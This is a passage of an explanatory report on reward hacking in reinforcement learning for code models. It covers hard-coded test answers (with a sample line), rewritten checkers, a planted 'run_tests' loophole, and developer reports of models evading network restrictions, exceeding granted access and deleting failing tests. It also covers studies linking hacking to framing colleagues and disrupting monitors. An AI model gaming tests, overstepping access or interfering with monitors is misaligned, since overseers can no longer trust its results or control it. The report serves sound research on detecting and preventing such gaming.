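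Repeating the experiment with four attempts would show whether partial credit is more useful when a model can revise its work. The binary reward should get the same bonus for quick solutions as VeRPO, so that the two rewards differ only in partial credit.

The most informative measurement would be how many problems each model solves among those the starting model never solved in, say, 128 attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues saw their largest effect on such problems, and an average over all problems can hide a gain on them. Li and colleagues' probe could also test whether the density-corrected reward moves the model towards correct solutions more often than the raw pass rate does, or mainly rewards different mistakes.

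## Whether rewards based only on results avoid the problem

A reward for passing tests pays nothing for empty syntax. But tests are checks too, and a program can sometimes pass them without doing the task. In the earlier task of printing the largest number, a model that has seen the four tests could end its program with this line:

```python
print(json.dumps({"largest": {3: 9, 7: 7, 12: 12, -5: -2}[nums[0]]}))
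```

The line looks up the first number of the input in a table of stored answers. The program passes all four tests and earns the full binary reward, but it crashes on any input whose first number is not in the table.

Programmers call this hard-coding. A model can also game a test by interfering with the checker, for example by deleting a failing test or replacing the checking function with one that always reports success.

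A program that games the tests earns a far larger reward than one that only parses. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct program, one that returns stored answers, and six that fail. Under a binary reward, GRPO gives both passing programs an advantage of about 1.73. Having a correct solution in the group discourages programs that only parse, but not programs that game the tests.

Tests are still usually harder to game than syntax checks. A model has to know the expected answers to hard-code them, and the program needs access to the checker to tamper with it. A designer can withhold both by hiding the tests and keeping them where the program can't change them. Neither precaution helps with a syntax check, because a useless program can parse whether or not the model knows about the check.

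### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could measure gaming exactly. The model must combine a set of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the function that checks the answer. Because it returns both files, it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the checker.

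The training reward consisted of a term for passing the returned test and a basic format term. The researchers also compared each expression with the original puzzle, but did not use this score in training. They counted a reply as hacking if it passed the returned test but failed the comparison.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the puzzle, so a reward with an obvious loophole does not always lead models to exploit it.

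The result changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed its test, including roughly 190 (about 1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began hacking during reinforcement learning, and both hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Neither had done so without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

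Training data with about 1% cheating examples was not enough to make every model hack often. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and the hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Hacking generally began earlier when the share was larger. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating examples matters, rather than the number, but the total was fixed, so both rose together and this experiment can't separate their effects.

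Comparing their two experiments better supports that conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after only 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made cheating less necessary.

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without fine-tuning, always changed the target instead. In one puzzle with a target of 57, it could only reach 175, so it changed the target to 175.

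The habit also carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. Khalifa and colleagues had a language model judge which of the programs that passed the visible tests had gamed them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to have done so rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. Another model was asked to write a function that finds the largest divisor of a number smaller than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, and its function returned 1 for every number. The HumanEval prompt had the same two-file layout as the puzzle, though, which probably made the transfer easier.

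The researchers then tried to suppress the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for each hack. Every hack in this setting makes a forbidden change to a file, so simply comparing the files can detect it. Even after the largest deduction, a hack scored 0.25 points, while a failed attempt scored zero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would favour the hack as strongly as before in a group without a correct solution. The penalty can therefore work only in groups that also contain correct solutions. It nevertheless kept hacking below 20%, and the model continued to improve at the puzzle. Telling the model not to change the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two such instructions reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero.

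*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested a different remedy on the same puzzle, an extra learned reward for resembling human demonstrations. The model trained with this reward solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true score and hacked very little, although 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks.

### One loophole or many

In experiments from December 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems and deliberately left a loophole in the evaluation. The evaluation called a function named `run_tests`, so a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt included the function's name but didn't describe the loophole.

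Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers. With 256 programs per update, that is about one attempt every four updates, yet the model learned to hack within 80 to 100 updates. After 200 updates, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

The researchers compared two ways to handle a detected hack. A penalty lowers its reward, while screening leaves it out of the update. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

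| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are hacks | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Second language model as judge | Some protection | Two runs learned to hack |

With perfect detection, both responses even produced better programmers than training without the loophole did. The researchers could not fully explain this.

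A detector that misses a few hacks can make a penalty ineffective. In this experiment a correct answer earned 3 points, and an answer in the right format earned another 0.5. When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time, one of the three runs learned to hack. They explain this by the average reward. If a caught hack keeps only its format bonus and one hack in ten escapes, a hack earns on average

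$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

while an ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5. Hacking therefore still pays better than failing honestly. A larger penalty, which would leave a caught hack with −0.5 points, would lower the average to −0.1. However, it would also punish correct programs more severely when the detector flags them by mistake.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, in the hope that it will not hack once the instruction is removed. Some runs ended with little hacking and others with a lot. Khalifa and colleagues had more success, nearly eliminating hacking in two of their models once they removed the instruction.

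*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that gaming was much harder to produce. It describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker and a secure one, and the difference between their rewards indicates how much a model is hacking. The models trained with reinforcement learning were Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one typical run, the difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed. The models hacked readily only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

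A likely reason for the contrast is the number of loopholes. In the LeetCode experiment, one loophole worked on every problem, so a model that found it by chance could use it everywhere. With 26 loopholes, one that works on one problem usually fails on the next. The model family can't explain the contrast, because both groups used Qwen3 models.

The model family does seem to matter in another EleutherAI experiment, which fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. When the prompt did ask, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so the models differed more in their tendency to hack than in their ability.

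### What developers and evaluators report

Gaming also occurs in the training of commercial models, and developers describe some of it in the system cards they publish with new models. In May 2025, Anthropic included tests for reward hacking in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to a passage from the card quoted in a Lean community (2025) discussion, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hard-code expected values and write insufficiently general solutions to pass tests.

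The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives rates from training itself. Anthropic had an automated system review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it gained more access to its environment than the task allowed. The card also mentions that the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code, but gives no rate.

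Anthropic also gave the model coding problems with no legitimate solution. The model hacked less often than its predecessors, but *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, still reports a rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. These rates are far higher than those from training because hacking was the only way to pass.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects similar cases from other organisations. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next blocked certain actions on GitHub, and their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair software, and the auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Better tests would not prevent this kind of gaming, because the retrieved program is correct.

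The independent *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 finished models took shortcuts in multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but the models could also find leftover answers, skip steps or edit the scoring script. The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero but was then trained mostly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs.

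Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on each of four families of tasks, but these rates don't fit the stated sample. With ten instances per family and six steps per instance, a single exploit would make the rate 1.7%. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is large enough that some error wouldn't eliminate it, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases gaming.

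Reward-hacking rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on how tempting the shortcuts are. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *EvilGenie* (2025) let coding agents see and edit the tests for LiveCodeBench problems, and both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code gamed some of them. Hidden tests detected little that a language-model judge had missed.

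Thaman prevented most of the exploits by moving the grader out of reach, removing leftover answers, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Together, these changes to the environment lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Exploits became more common on harder versions of the tasks, where even the two Claude models that had used none on the standard versions used some.

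The newest models cheat less on some tests, possibly because they recognise them as tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that described the task as a test of behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%, but the same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1. peralice calls these findings tentative, after only a couple of days' work.

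### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to game tests may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025 for models trained in the company's own coding environments. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

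Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on programming-contest problems with three known loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt but told the models not to use them. All four learned to hack anyway under most settings. In another version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

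The wider misconduct was less consistent. The next table shows the results for the Olmo models trained on the documents. Each model has two runs with different random seeds.

| Model and run | Average misconduct score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
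| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages are consistent with six equally weighted tests, in which case the test about framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first row. The increase was also less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its score rose slightly even in a comparison run without loopholes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the artificial documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so hacking caused only part of the total.

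OpenAI's results are mixed too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from the o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning. It scored 0% on the main test for wider misconduct, as did the comparison models. However, it became more deceptive about its tool use during training, while a model that had not learned to hack became less so.

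### Format and schema checks in these studies

These studies show that rewards based only on results have weaknesses of their own, but none tested whether adding syntax or schema credit makes a model more or less likely to game its tests. That would take two training runs that are identical except for the credit.

Several of the training rewards did include a format term. Golechha and colleagues gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for laying out the reasoning as required, and the LeetCode experiment gave a half-point format bonus. The same LeetCode training without the loophole produced almost no hacking, so the format bonus cannot have caused the hacking by itself. Nearly every answer earned the bonus, so it usually cancelled out of the advantages.

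Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate the effect of a reward for results, because R1-Zero's reward also had a format term. The two models also differ in other ways.

The closest parallel to an output-schema term is a run by R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark. The task was to train a small prediction model and report three measures of its accuracy. A checking script required the three numbers and the trained model's file, but never opened the file. R1-Zero read the script, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The same weakness let an empty selection pass Massoudi and colleagues' check for the `selection` field. But R1-Zero had already been trained, so the run shows only that it could exploit a shallow schema check, not that training on such a check had taught it to.

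One of EleutherAI's 26 exploits resembles a structure term. The flawed checker accepts any program that contains a particular string in a comment, much as Massoudi and colleagues' keyword check does. But EleutherAI's checker gives full credit for the comment, while the keyword bonus was only a small part of the reward.

### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Even a tamper-proof checker misses some faults. In text-to-SQL, a reward like the one in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* depends on what a query returns, so a badly written query that returns the right result earns full credit. For example, a query that counts enrolled female students might join an unnecessary table of courses. If the count is still right, the reward gives the model no reason to leave that table out.

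Nair and colleagues measure this by comparing the average reward of queries with and without the error, as in their estimates for Reasoning-SQL. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, this reward error sensitivity is

$$\text{RES}(R,e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|.$$

Their theorem concerns the case where the difference is zero. If training subtracts the average reward, queries with and without the error then have the same average advantage, so the updates do not systematically make the error rarer.

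The average reward can differ between queries with and without an error even if the error itself never changes a result. For example, if 40% of queries with a needless join are correct, compared with 60% of the others, the sensitivity is 0.2. The join may be harmless but tend to occur alongside mistakes that make the result wrong. Training could then make the join less common because of that association. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can change how often an error occurs.

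They tested the theorem in a simulation where the two kinds of error occur independently. They trained a simple policy, rather than a language model, with one probability for join errors and another for errors in the query's conditions. The probabilities started at 0.20 and 0.30, and the join errors never affected the result. After 2,000 GRPO updates with a reward for correct results, the probability of a join error was still 0.20, while the probability of a condition error had fallen to 0.004.

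In another version, 30% of the join errors changed the result. The reward for correct results reduced join errors to 0.054 after 500 updates. A reward that also gave credit for avoiding each error reduced them to 0.021, or to 0.033 when the error detectors made frequent mistakes.

The simulation confirms the mathematics, but its outcome follows almost directly from its assumptions. The real error counts come from four systems that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet without training it. A detector flagged needless joins in 5% to 12% of their queries. In the most accurate system, nearly half of the flagged queries returned the right result. These counts show that such errors are common, but not that they persist after training with a reward based only on results.

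Of these errors, a needless join is less serious because it mainly makes a query slower and more fragile. A query that uses the wrong column is wrong even when that column happens to hold the right value, and it will fail on other data. Running each query on several altered copies of the database would expose many wrong-column errors without partial credit, but not a join that never changes the result.

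Nair and colleagues propose extra reward terms for errors that no result can reveal, but some of these terms have the same weakness as other partial credit. One term rewards the share of a query's conditions that match at least one row. A query that searches for "Female" in a database that stores "F" scores zero because its only condition matches nothing. Adding the pointless conditions `id > 0`, `id > 1` and `id > 2` would raise the score to 0.75, but the result would still be wrong.

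A designer could close this loophole for wrong queries by adding the extra terms only when a query returns the right result, since they are most useful for faults in those queries. The reward would still favour a correct query without the needless join over a correct one with it. Nair and colleagues' reward adds the extra terms for wrong queries as well, and they have not yet trained a language model with it.
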